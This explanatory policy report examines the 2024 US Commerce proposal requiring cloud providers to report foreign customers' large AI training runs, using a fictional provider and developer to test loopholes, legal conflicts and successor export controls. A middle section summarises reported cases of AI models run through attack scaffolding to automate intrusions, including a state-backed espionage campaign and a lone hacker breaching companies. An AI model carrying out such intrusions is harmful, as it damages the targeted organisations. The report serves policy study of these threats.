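Reporting would also depend on who the provider is. In 2021, several commenters told Commerce that the original order did not extend to the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Commerce agreed, and its 2024 proposal states that such a subsidiary is not a US provider. A German branch of Prairie Cloud, the fictional American provider, would have to report foreign customers, but a German subsidiary would not.

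The exclusion may be narrower than it looks, because a subsidiary that sells time on its parent's machines could count as a foreign reseller and would then have to send reports to the parent. A subsidiary would clearly be excluded only if it ran its own machines outside the United States.

A provider has to check all its customers to find the foreign ones. BSA complained that in practice this would include examining documents in different languages and searching for owners. This is a serious objection to identity checks on every small account, but it matters much less for training reports, because a provider negotiating a $100 million contract will normally find out who owns the customer anyway.

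### Four developers

Suppose several companies each train a model like Fjordtale's, with about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations on a cluster fast enough to meet the interim test. The models are equally capable, and each company trains for itself. The provider knows what the customer is doing.

| Developer | Machines | Would a cloud provider have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company | Rented from an American provider | Yes |
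| Chinese company | Rented from an American provider | Yes |
| Chinese company | Rented from an American provider's subsidiary in Singapore, which owns and runs them there | No, because the subsidiary is not a US provider |
| Chinese company | Rented from a Chinese provider | No, because the provider is foreign |
| American company with American owners | Rented from an American provider | No, because the customer is a US person |
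| Company of any nationality | Its own, in its own data centre | No, because there is no cloud provider |

Prairie would have to report Fjordtale even though Norway is a NATO ally and the model is for translation. If Fjordtale objected to giving the US government details of its security incidents, it could switch to a European cloud. In a comment from the Georgetown research centre CSET, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) warned that the duty could push both well-meaning and malicious developers towards foreign providers.

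A Chinese company could avoid a report in the same way. The US-China Business Council named Huawei and Alibaba as the largest cloud providers after the American ones, and Commerce had no power under the two orders to make either of them report. Export controls, which are a separate body of law, might limit which chips the company could use. The companies that most wanted to hide a training run from the US government would have the most reason to choose one of these routes, so Commerce would probably have learned most about foreign developers who did not mind being reported.

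American developers often rent computing power too. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud. Biden's order separately required American developers to report themselves, so the cloud rule left them out deliberately. A provider would still have to report an American customer that was training a reportable model for a foreign client.

A company that trains a model in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it. Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ operations, would not have been reported, both because xAI is American and because it trained the model on its own cluster in Memphis. A foreign company could also buy chips and install them in a rented hall in Virginia. The landlord would not have to report, because it would supply space and electricity but no computing service. Most companies cannot afford to build a data centre, but the developers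 of the largest models are the most likely to be able to.

### Do attackers train their own models?

Commerce justified the training reports by pointing to foreign attackers who "could use" large American clusters to train models that assist or automate their attacks, but gave no example of anyone doing so. A 2024 article in Lawfare similarly warned that a hostile country or group might use a cutting-edge AI system to write malicious code, look for vulnerable networks or trick people into revealing passwords.

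As predicted, attackers do use advanced AI for these purposes, but in the known cases they used models that someone else had trained. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted this in 2024, citing criminals' use of Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They asked why Commerce considered monitoring training more important than monitoring the use of finished models.

Anthropic says it disrupted an espionage campaign in November 2025. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* reports that a group backed by China used Anthropic's Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of each operation, with human operators stepping in at only four to six important decisions per intrusion. The group chose an American company's commercial model even though it had a government's backing.

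Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used no more techniques than groups it rated as medium risk. It attributed the difference to how the attackers used an AI agent to coordinate the attack. They had built scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and passes the results of one step to the next. Writing scaffolding does not involve training a model, so even a very dangerous system of this kind would not lead to a training report.

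Individuals can do something similar. In July 2026, Lawfare described a report by OALABS Research on a single hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. OALABS learned this from a copy of the hacker's working files, which came from a compromised computer the hacker was using to launch attacks. The original identity checks might not have helped much here either, since the records for a hijacked machine would initially lead investigators to its owner.

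#### Open models and resold access

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on defence against cyberattacks, warned about a wider trend on 24 November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC blamed the spread of software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

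An API lets a customer's software use a model running on the developer's computers. Illegal resellers sell API access, so an attacker can use a commercial model without opening an account with its developer. The attack software is also easy to obtain. Security professionals originally used such tools to test their clients' defences. The NCSC named six, of which Artex was the most prominent. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

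None of these attackers needed a large training run. The NCSC said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacks, and that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The tools' advantages were speed, persistence and low cost. An attacker searching thousands of organisations for forgotten passwords has little reason to pay for a large training run when a free model is good enough.

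AISI found that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, which gives attackers even less reason to train their own. Lawfare cautioned in July 2026 that attackers could not simply tell an open-weight model to run an entire campaign, though experts were using such models to work faster and find vulnerabilities. Groups that fine-tune these models need little computation of their own.

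A further problem for a rule about foreign developers is that attackers do not choose models according to whether the developer is American or foreign. American companies developed all the models named in these cases (Llama 2, Claude and GPT-5.2), so a cloud provider would not have had to report their training even if it had exceeded the threshold. The NCSC's warning, as Martin reported it, does not name the open models that attackers preferred, and some may well be Chinese.

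### What might investigators be missing?

This evidence shows much more about common attackers than about the most capable states. An AI company can examine how customers misuse its products, but it cannot observe a government that has built its own AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. It added that sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the company's data probably understates their activity.

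The NCSC draws on a broader range of incidents, but its November warning concerns attacks that are easy to notice. It called the current tools noisy and said future ones might be stealthier. Even when investigators catch an attack, the traces on a victim's network may not reveal which model the attacker used, let alone where it was trained.

An earlier NCSC assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, allows for the possibility that Commerce feared. In the assessment, published in May 2025 and based partly on classified intelligence, the agency expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open models, as the later cases show. It also said that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to exploit AI fully in advanced operations. It suggested that some skilled attackers might build "sovereign AI systems" dedicated to finding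 and exploiting vulnerabilities.

It is quite possible that a government has trained a hacking model in secret, but much less likely that it did so under its own name on rented American servers, because the provider would keep records of every login and American investigators could demand them. A government able to afford such a project could use a data centre in its own country or a friendly country's cloud, and the operators of those would not have to report anything to the Commerce Department.

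A foreign AI developer that is short of advanced chips at home might rent them in the United States through a front company. The US-China Business Council warned that state-supported attackers are among the most likely to pass successfully as US persons. An attacker who wants a small server can do so by stealing an American's login. A stolen login would hardly work for a cluster of 60,000 chips, because the real customer would soon notice the bill. A front company with an American manager and no obvious foreign owner would be more convincing, and the beneficial ownership test could miss it.

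The reports would have been more useful in a case where a foreign company trains a model openly for ordinary business purposes and its government later gives the model to hackers. The company would have no reason to hide the training, so American officials could learn about the model from a report months before anyone misused it. This is a better argument for covering lawful developers than the possibility of a hacker training a model from scratch. It depends on the company renting from an American provider, and on officials being able to guess which of the many lawful models might later be misused.

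### Should the duty cover only some countries?

In a joint letter published by CCIA, eleven industry associations asked Commerce to consider limiting the AI reports to "countries of concern". They feared that the proposal would damage relations with allies that rely on American clouds. They did not say which countries should count as being of concern.

The US Chamber of Commerce, which also signed that letter, proposed in a separate comment that the identity checks be limited to customers from countries of concern (Voci, 2024). Failing that, it said, the Commerce Department should at least exempt the main US security and trade partners, including NATO members, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). If the department had applied the same exemption to training reports, Prairie would not have had to report Fjordtale. BSA suggested exempting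 lower-risk governments, since foreign public bodies also rent cloud services.

One argument for a narrower rule is privacy. European officials had long worried about American agencies' access to data held by American cloud companies, and Voci warned that the identity rules could threaten the arrangement under which personal data had flowed freely from the European Union to American companies since July 2023. Another argument is that American cloud companies could lose customers, in Europe to local providers and in emerging markets to Huawei or Alibaba. The Chamber's members would have borne the cost of the rules, so its predictions may be too pessimistic. But Feldgoise and Dohmen, who did not represent cloud companies, also expected allies to object to reports on their own developers' models.

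They concluded from it instead that Commerce should go ahead with the identity checks, despite their limitations, but hold back the AI reports until allies had agreed to introduce complementary rules. Exempting allied countries would reduce the number of reports, whereas this plan would eventually make more providers collect them. The plan would also close some of the escape routes in the table, but only after negotiations that could take years, and China would have no reason to join.

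A list of countries would create its own loopholes. If Commerce judged a company by where it was organised, a Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary in an exempt country. If it went by the owners' nationality instead, scattered shareholders would pose the same difficulty as in the Delaware example. Voci's own objection to identity checks also applies, because an attacker who can pose as an American can presumably pose as someone from an exempt country.

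Another option is to name the organisations whose training must be reported. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper on export controls, proposed restricting cloud access for organisations on the US government's Entity List, then extending the restrictions to others once the risks from advanced models became significant. Commerce could have phased in training reports in the same way. Providers would find a list of names easier to use than a general description of dangerous customers, and allied companies would mostly be unaffected. But officials can list only organisations they already know about, so they would miss a new front company.

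#### Does nationality affect the risk?

Some of the arguments against the proposal cast doubt on any rule based on nationality. Voci noted that the Chamber's members already try to stop abuse of their services whether the culprit is American or foreign. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that the harm a powerful model causes depends largely on how people use it, which nobody knows during training. If companies incorporated in two different countries train and publish the same model, a hacker can download either version and do the same things with it.

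A developer's nationality affects what the government can do about a dangerous model. American officials can question an American developer, search its offices or take it to court, but they may have to rely on a cloud provider's records if the developer is in Shenzhen. This is a sensible reason to collect more information from providers about foreign customers than about domestic ones.

It is also a reason to focus on countries whose authorities would not cooperate. If officials were worried about Fjordtale's model, they could ask the Norwegian government for help. A narrower duty would therefore still have given Commerce most of the information it could not get by other means. It would have suited Raimondo's aim of watching Chinese developers on American clouds better than it suited Commerce's stated aim of finding models useful to attackers, because attackers can use a Norwegian or American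 model as easily as a Chinese one.

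## What could the government do with the reports?

A training report would have let Commerce ask questions, inspect the cloud provider and recommend precautions. It would not have given Commerce grounds to stop the training, because the power to block cloud accounts depends on evidence of hacking. Nobody would have had to test the model, and its developer would have had no obligations to the government.

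### After the report arrives

Prairie Cloud, the fictional American provider, reported Fjordtale's planned training run on 17 March, about six weeks before it was due to start. Section 7.308 of Commerce's proposal sets no deadline for reviewing such a report and no test for whether the training is cause for concern.

Officials could ask follow-up questions, but only of the provider or a foreign reseller. If they wanted the results of Fjordtale's safety tests, they would have to ask Prairie, which would have to ask Fjordtale. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024), whose members include cloud companies, said this would put providers in an almost impossible position, because they would owe the government information that customers were unlikely to give them. New contracts could require customers to answer, but providers would have to renegotiate existing ones, and a customer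 in the middle of a training run would have little reason to agree.

Commerce could also assess whether Prairie was following the rules. When choosing which providers to assess, it would consider whether foreign customers were using their services to train reportable models, so an honest report could lead to an assessment. Prairie would have to hand over its written Customer Identification Program within ten days of a request.

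After an assessment, officials could recommend measures to address "any risk" that someone would use Prairie's services to train a "foreign-owned" reportable model. They would not need evidence that anyone planned to misuse the model. They might suggest that Prairie turn the customer away or tighten controls on who can copy the weights. Prairie could probably refuse, since the penalties apply to a provider that ignores a "direction, determination, or condition", not a recommendation. But ignoring a recommendation is one reason Commerce would consider a provider risky, so refusing could bring more inspections.

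The closest thing to a power to stop the training is one clause that lets Commerce refer a transaction, or a class of them, for review under its technology supply chain rules. Those rules, which stem from a 2019 Trump order, allow Commerce to ban deals. But they are aimed at technology supplied by companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and here the supplier would be American. Commerce would have had trouble using them against a Chinese company renting Prairie's servers, and even more trouble with a Norwegian one.

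### Why special measures would rarely apply

Under section 7.307, as in Trump's 2021 order, Commerce must make a finding about malicious cyber activity before it can use special measures to block or restrict cloud accounts. A company that trains a model on servers it pays for has not attacked anyone, so a report about the training would not support a finding against it, however powerful the model.

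A hacking group that trained a model for its own attacks would be a harder case. Commerce could argue that the group had obtained the servers "for use in" malicious activity, even if the group had not yet used them in an attack. But Commerce would need evidence of the group's plans, and the training report does not have to include the model's purpose. That evidence would have to come from intelligence or an earlier attack, and Commerce could then act without the report.

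Commerce could also stop lawful training as a side effect of a measure against hackers. If it found that enough attackers in one country were using American clouds, it could bar everyone there from holding an account, including AI developers. This would appeal to an official who wanted to keep Chinese companies away from American chips. But Commerce would still have to base the ban on hacking, and the ban could also cut off shops and universities. BSA wanted Commerce to try diplomacy first and to consider whether a ban would send customers to foreign clouds.

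A special measure might take effect too late to affect a training run. Commerce said in its explanation of the rule that a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, but the text of the regulation gives providers at least 180 days from the decision. If Commerce had evidence that Fjordtale was a front for hackers and acted on 17 March, a 30-day delay would mean Prairie had to close the account in mid-April, before training began. With a 180-day delay, Prairie could wait until 13 September, three months after the forty-day run had ended.

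Attackers also move faster than that, but a ban on a known group would at least apply to the next servers it tried to rent. But a ban on Fjordtale in September would come too late to stop a training run it had finished in June.

### Who did it, and what can it do?

Identity records help hacking investigations because the main thing investigators usually don't know is who the attacker is. But when a company trains a large model, its identity is often the easiest thing to find out. Fjordtale, for example, signed the contract in its own name and wants people to buy its software. Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek advertise their models and publish the weights.

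| | Hacking case | Training case |
|---|---|---|
| What officials usually know first | What the server did | Who the customer is |
| What they still need | Who was using the server | What the model can do and how well the developer protects it |
| What an identity record adds | A name, and payments and logins to compare with other accounts | The owners' names, and confirmation that the company rents American servers |
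| Useful next step | Obtain more records through legal process | Test the model and inspect its security |

The proposal does not provide for any step after a report of AI training. It would not require a foreign developer to submit its model for testing or let anyone inspect its security. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could evaluate Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because anyone can download it. If a developer kept its model private, a report would not give CAISI the same access.

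The estimated number of operations is the only item in the report that gives evidence of what the model might be able to do. It is weak evidence, because some developers need far less computation than others to build an equally capable model. Officials can use the completion date to estimate when there will be a model to test.

The security answers are more helpful. Whoever steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it, so Commerce had good reason to ask how the weights are stored and whether anyone has taken them before. Fjordtale disclosed that a contractor had copied its source code, and an official could ask what changes Fjordtale had made since. But officials would rely on the developer's own account, passed on by a provider that could not check most of it.

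Identity would matter more if the customer were hiding who owned it. The ownership details might show that a small company in Singapore belonged to a supplier of the Chinese army, which would give officials a reason to investigate a training run that had looked ordinary. This is much closer to the problem the identity rules were written to solve.

#### Reports before there is a model

Prairie would file its report before Fjordtale had a model to test. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that many worrying capabilities are not well understood until after extensive red-teaming, and sometimes not until the model has been released and caused harm. A developer might also train a model several times, exceeding the computation threshold each time, and find dangerous abilities only in the last version.

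However, the proposal does not require a report when training ends. Commerce could ask for one, but someone there would have to remember to in June. Fjordtale's contract with Prairie would be over by then, and unless Fjordtale wanted to rent more chips, it would have little reason to help Prairie answer.

### The exemption for good security

Under section 7.306, a provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse of its services. The programme would have to set out the warning signs of malicious activity and include ways to detect them and respond, for example by closing an account. Senior management or the board would have to approve it, and the provider would have to train its staff and keep the programme up to date. Commerce would also consider whether the provider helped the police and shared data with other providers.

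The exemption would not cover training reports. This is sensible, because a provider's skill at catching hackers is little evidence of whether its customers are training large models. There is also a legal reason. Trump's order allowed exemptions from the identity checks, and Biden's allowed them for checks by foreign resellers, but Biden's included none for the training reports.

But an exempt provider would not have to follow some of the rules that help Commerce check those reports. It would no longer have to file the yearly certification that describes its tools for detecting training runs. One paragraph of section 7.306 also excuses exempt providers from compliance assessments, although another paragraph leaves the assessments out of the exemption.

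The large cloud companies are the most likely to host a reportable run, and they would probably also be among the best placed to earn an exemption. Exempt companies would still have to report training, but Commerce might no longer have its routine ways of checking whether they looked for it. Commerce seems to have written the exemption for the hacking rules and then excluded the AI reports from it without working through the consequences. It also offered no relief to providers that were especially good at detecting training or protecting model weights.

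The industry doubted that the exemption was worth much, even for its original purpose. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and domain registries, called the exemption's benefits "more illusory than real". Commerce had set no deadline for deciding applications and could revoke an exemption at any time without meeting any stated conditions. The coalition also pointed out that one of the warning signs is suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can spot only if it collects identity evidence.

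BSA supported the idea of an exemption because it thought good security practices would do more to stop abuse than collecting customer data. It wanted providers to qualify automatically if they met recognised standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications. Automatic qualification would be simpler, but more providers would then report AI training without a Customer Identification Program to draw on.

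### Would the reports break the law?

Prairie might break the Stored Communications Act by sending Commerce a customer's name. The Act bans giving "any governmental entity" information about a customer (U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, 2010). The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, quoted this ban in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) and argued that the training reports directly conflicted with it. The Act protects foreign customers as well as American ones.

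The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) notes that the Act has exceptions, such as when the government compels disclosure. The Act specifies what kinds of compulsion count, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) and SIIA both argued that a regulation is not one of them. Commerce might respond that a regulation with heavy penalties does compel disclosure.

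An executive order cannot change this. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, noted that Congress could have added an exception for emergencies declared by the president but did not. Congress added the exception for threats to life after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which suggests that it would add exceptions when it wanted them.

#### Records kept and records sent

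The original identity checks mostly avoid this difficulty because the provider keeps the records until investigators ask about a particular account. A report on Fjordtale would reach Commerce without an investigation, so the problem would be hard to fix by adding a subpoena. The Center for Democracy & Technology listed the legal processes the government could use to get a customer's basic details: a subpoena in a criminal investigation, an administrative subpoena where a law provides for one, or a national security letter in an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying. Fjordtale is not suspected of a crime or spying, so only an administrative subpoena might be available. Commerce would have to show that it had the power to issue one, and would probably have to do so for each customer.

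Commerce could use a subpoena to get basic details about a customer, such as name and payment method. The details of the training run are also information about a customer, but they are not among those basic details, so Commerce would probably need a court order to get them, as it might for the IP addresses. If so, the information Commerce most needed to understand the model would be harder to obtain than the customer's name.

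SIIA also argued that requiring providers to log foreign customers' IP addresses would make them use a "pen register", a device that records the addressing details of communications and is generally illegal to use without a court order. This objection would affect the identity checks as well. It is weaker, because the law lets providers record such details to run their services and protect them from abuse, and most cloud companies already do. It would be stronger if the rule made a provider collect addresses it had no use for.

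#### Possible replies

Salgado and Litt accepted that Commerce might have an explanation, but found no mention of the conflict in the proposal. Besides relying on IEEPA's broad wording, Commerce could point to customers' consent, since the Act lets a provider disclose records if the customer agrees. The Center for Democracy & Technology said this exception did not apply, and the proposal did not tell providers to ask for consent. Commerce could have added such a requirement, and customers who refused would have to rent elsewhere. Consent would be fairly convincing in a $120 million contract, which both sides' lawyers would read, but much less so as a box to tick when opening a small account.

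A provider could also argue that the Act does not cover it because it does not serve the public. This argument might work for a company that rented a whole data centre to one or two chosen customers, but it would not work for a large cloud company that sells to almost anyone.

### What officials could learn

The best argument for the reports is that Commerce knew very little about foreign use of American clouds. It could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because the providers kept that information confidential. It hoped to make better estimates once providers reported on their resellers. Training reports could likewise have shown which countries' companies were renting large clusters, how big their training runs were and which chips they used.

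The two aims require different information, as BSA's objection to another part of the proposal shows. Commerce wanted providers to disclose how many customers they had and to describe their customer bases abroad. BSA replied that this information would not help stop cyberattacks, because specific people carry them out, not "customer bases." That is a reasonable objection to a hacking rule, but an official studying foreign demand for computing power would want this information.

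The reports could also have guided later policy. If a year of reports had shown that hardly any foreign company came near 10²⁶ operations on American servers, Commerce would have had a good reason not to restrict access. If they had shown dozens of large runs by companies linked to foreign armed forces, the department could have asked Congress for stronger powers.

The other benefit is early warning. Commerce would have heard about Fjordtale's model twelve weeks before training finished. Officials could have used that time to speak to the Norwegian government, arrange a voluntary test or prepare software companies for a model that might find flaws in their products.

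SIIA feared that irrelevant reports would overwhelm the Bureau of Industry and Security. This seems unlikely with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because Epoch AI expected few models to exceed it by the start of 2027. The risk would be greater if Commerce interpreted the words "could result" literally.

Commerce could plan policy without customers' names, using yearly totals from providers by country and size of training run. If each total covered enough companies, the totals would reveal far less about any one customer and probably avoid the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Early warning would require names, because officials cannot contact a developer or its government without knowing who the developer is.

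## Is the reporting duty in force, and which laws now do its job?

American cloud providers have never had to report foreign customers who train AI models. President Trump revoked the order that called for the reports, and Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule that would have required them. Other laws, export rules and voluntary schemes now serve part of the same purpose. Most of them apply to AI developers or chip sales, and none of those in force in early December 2026 requires a cloud provider to tell the government what its customers are training.

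### The two orders

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

Trump left his 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, in place. The White House notice of 24 March 2026, which extended the cyber emergency, lists both that order and Biden's among the steps taken to address the emergency, but mentions a revocation only for Biden's. Biden had also treated the 2021 order as current. When he changed the criteria for cyber sanctions four days before leaving office, his message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2025), described the 2021 order as part of the continuing emergency.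 The emergency will lapse on 1 April 2027 unless the president renews it again.

However, the 2021 order only tells Commerce to write regulations. Until Commerce finishes them, cloud providers do not have to run the identity checks either.

### What became of the 2024 proposal?

In late 2024, the cloud rule (identifying number 0694-AJ35) was still on Commerce's published agenda of rules in progress, along with a separate rule for surveying AI developers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

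Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the highlights of the next agenda, the spring 2025 edition. They include the developer survey, at the final rule stage, but not the cloud customer rule. They also include a proposed rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", which is easy to mistake for the cloud customer rule but belongs to the technology supply chain rules.

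The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 to October 2026. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists neither the cloud rule nor the developer survey among the short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn entries. This is weak evidence, because the firm covered only rules that affect international trade and may have left out both for that reason.

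AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted when AGORA collected the text in March 2025. Most likely, Commerce has stopped working on the rule without finalising or formally withdrawing it.

Commerce can leave the proposed rule pending indefinitely because a proposal has no legal effect. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was harder to set aside. It was already law when Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised that the Diffusion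 Rule therefore remained legally in effect. Commerce formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### What could survive on the 2021 order?

The authority line of Commerce's 2024 proposal, which lists the laws and orders it rests on, cites Executive Order 13984 but not 14110, so revoking 14110 left the proposal's listed authority intact. But the proposal's statement of purpose mentions both orders, and Commerce can use emergency powers only as far as the president has delegated them. Order 13984, issued in 2021, delegated them for tracing and blocking hackers.

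The identity checks on direct foreign customers, the special measures and the exemption for good security all come from the 2021 order. Commerce could issue them as a final rule almost unchanged, but it would be relying on public comments from early 2024.

Requiring foreign resellers to check their own customers has a weaker legal basis, because the instruction to do so came from Biden. Commerce could argue that the original checks are of little use without reseller checks, since the 2021 order states that resellers help attackers hide. Commerce could also use special measures to set conditions on a particular reseller's accounts, but only after a finding about malicious cyber activity.

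The training reports have the weakest legal basis. The 2021 order does not mention AI, and it calls for providers to keep records, not to send in reports when nobody is investigating. Commerce could argue that the reports help it find attackers, but it would have to defend that argument without a presidential order linking the two.

If Commerce finished only the part that rests on the 2021 order, Prairie Cloud, the fictional provider, would verify Fjordtale's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Investigators could ask for those records, but Commerce would receive no report of the training run.

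A president who wanted the reports back could restore the instruction with a short order, without declaring a new emergency. The order would not resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

### The other measures

The cloud duty was poorly matched to its purpose in three ways. It used the amount of computation to identify models that are good at hacking, it targeted customers because they were foreign, and it required providers to report facts that only the developer knew. The measures below avoid only some of these problems.

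| Measure | Trigger | Who has to act | Whose computing or models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider reports (2024 proposal) | A deal that could result in a reportable model | US cloud providers | Foreign customers' | Apparently dormant; Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Developer survey (2024 proposal) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations per second | Developers and cluster owners that are US persons | Their own | Apparently not final |
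| Training guidance (May 2025) | Knowledge that training will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Chip exporters, and Americans who assist | Parties based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries, including China | Explains existing controls |
| Chip licences for China (January 2026) | An application to sell certain chips | Exporter and Chinese buyer | The buyer's and its customers' | In force |
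| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Computing worth about 760 H100s, supplied from an overseas data centre | Chip exporters and data centres | Companies based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled chips | Whoever Commerce decides to regulate | Foreign users' | Passed the House |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers | Their own | SB 53 in force; RAISE due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
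| Federal order (June 2026) | A classified test of hacking ability | Developers who volunteer | Their own | Voluntary |
| White House accord (September 2026) | A company's agreement | Companies that sign | Their own | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Differs between proposals | Mainly AI developers | Their own | Not law |

### The developer survey

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry out the other half of Biden's scheme, which required reports from developers and cluster owners. US persons would have to notify Commerce each quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Commerce would then send them questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order, including red-team results.

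Developers answer the survey themselves, so it does not depend on what cloud providers know. Commerce also settled one doubt about the interim test by specifying that a cluster's speed excludes sparsity, which rules out Nvidia's highest advertised figures. The threshold mismatch would remain at first, because computation alone would determine who had to answer, but the test results could then show what the model can do.

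Prairie would have to report its cluster, which runs at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, but not that Fjordtale was renting it. The survey doesn't cover Fjordtale because it is neither American nor located in the United States. The cloud reports were meant to fill this gap.

The survey relies on the Defense Production Act, which Commerce already uses for other industrial surveys, so it could continue without Biden's order more easily than the cloud reports could. It was on the spring 2025 agenda, months after the order was revoked, which suggests that officials at least considered finishing it.

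### Export controls

Export controls have changed the most. They now serve the purpose Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described in 2024, which was to keep Chinese developers from renting chips they could not buy.

On 13 May 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a policy statement on AI training, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* summarises. The bureau warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train models for parties based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who knowingly supported such training might also need a licence.

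The guidance could therefore apply to Prairie if it rented servers in Virginia to a Chinese intelligence contractor. It has no computing threshold, and it targets a dangerous use rather than every foreign customer. But the knowledge mismatch remains severe, because a provider that cannot see its customer's code would have to know what the finished model was for. The guidance also does not require anyone to report a customer, so a provider that suspects a military purpose can turn the customer away without telling anyone.

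#### Customer checks by the buyer

Know-your-customer rules have also spread through the chip trade. In January 2025 the bureau introduced a vetting form as part of a rule on chip factories and packaging companies, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Those checks apply to chipmaking, so they don't cover who later rents the chips.

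The licensing rule of January 2026 comes closer to doing the reporting duty's job. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The exporter has to show, among other things, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes the requirement as covering know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards.

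This makes the company that deals with the users responsible for the check, which helps with identity and hardware, but American officials have the least power to inspect that company. If a Chinese data centre rented H200s to a military laboratory, the exporter would depend on the data centre's own screening to find out. The type of chip triggers the check, so the threshold mismatch does not arise in the same form, but nobody has to report large training runs.

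#### The remote-access rule

Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to receive advanced chips even through subsidiaries abroad. The rollback of the Diffusion Rule created some doubt about this requirement, but the bureau confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent chips in a Singapore data centre owned by someone else.

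The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Its stated aim is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced AI models on American chips, so the government no longer has to present oversight of AI training as a response to cyberattacks.

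The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit score is the same, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Multiplying by bit length therefore removes the dispute over number formats that Biden's interim test left open. About 760 H100s reach the limit, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

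That is less than a hundredth of the cluster speed in Biden's test. At 40 per cent of top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could perform about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, in a little over five months. So a Chinese company could stay just under the limit and still train a fairly strong model, provided it could wait that long and the data centre had no other such customers. The limit appears to apply to all such customers combined. Morrison Foerster notes that it also adds up linked data centres, which would make it harder for a company to avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites.

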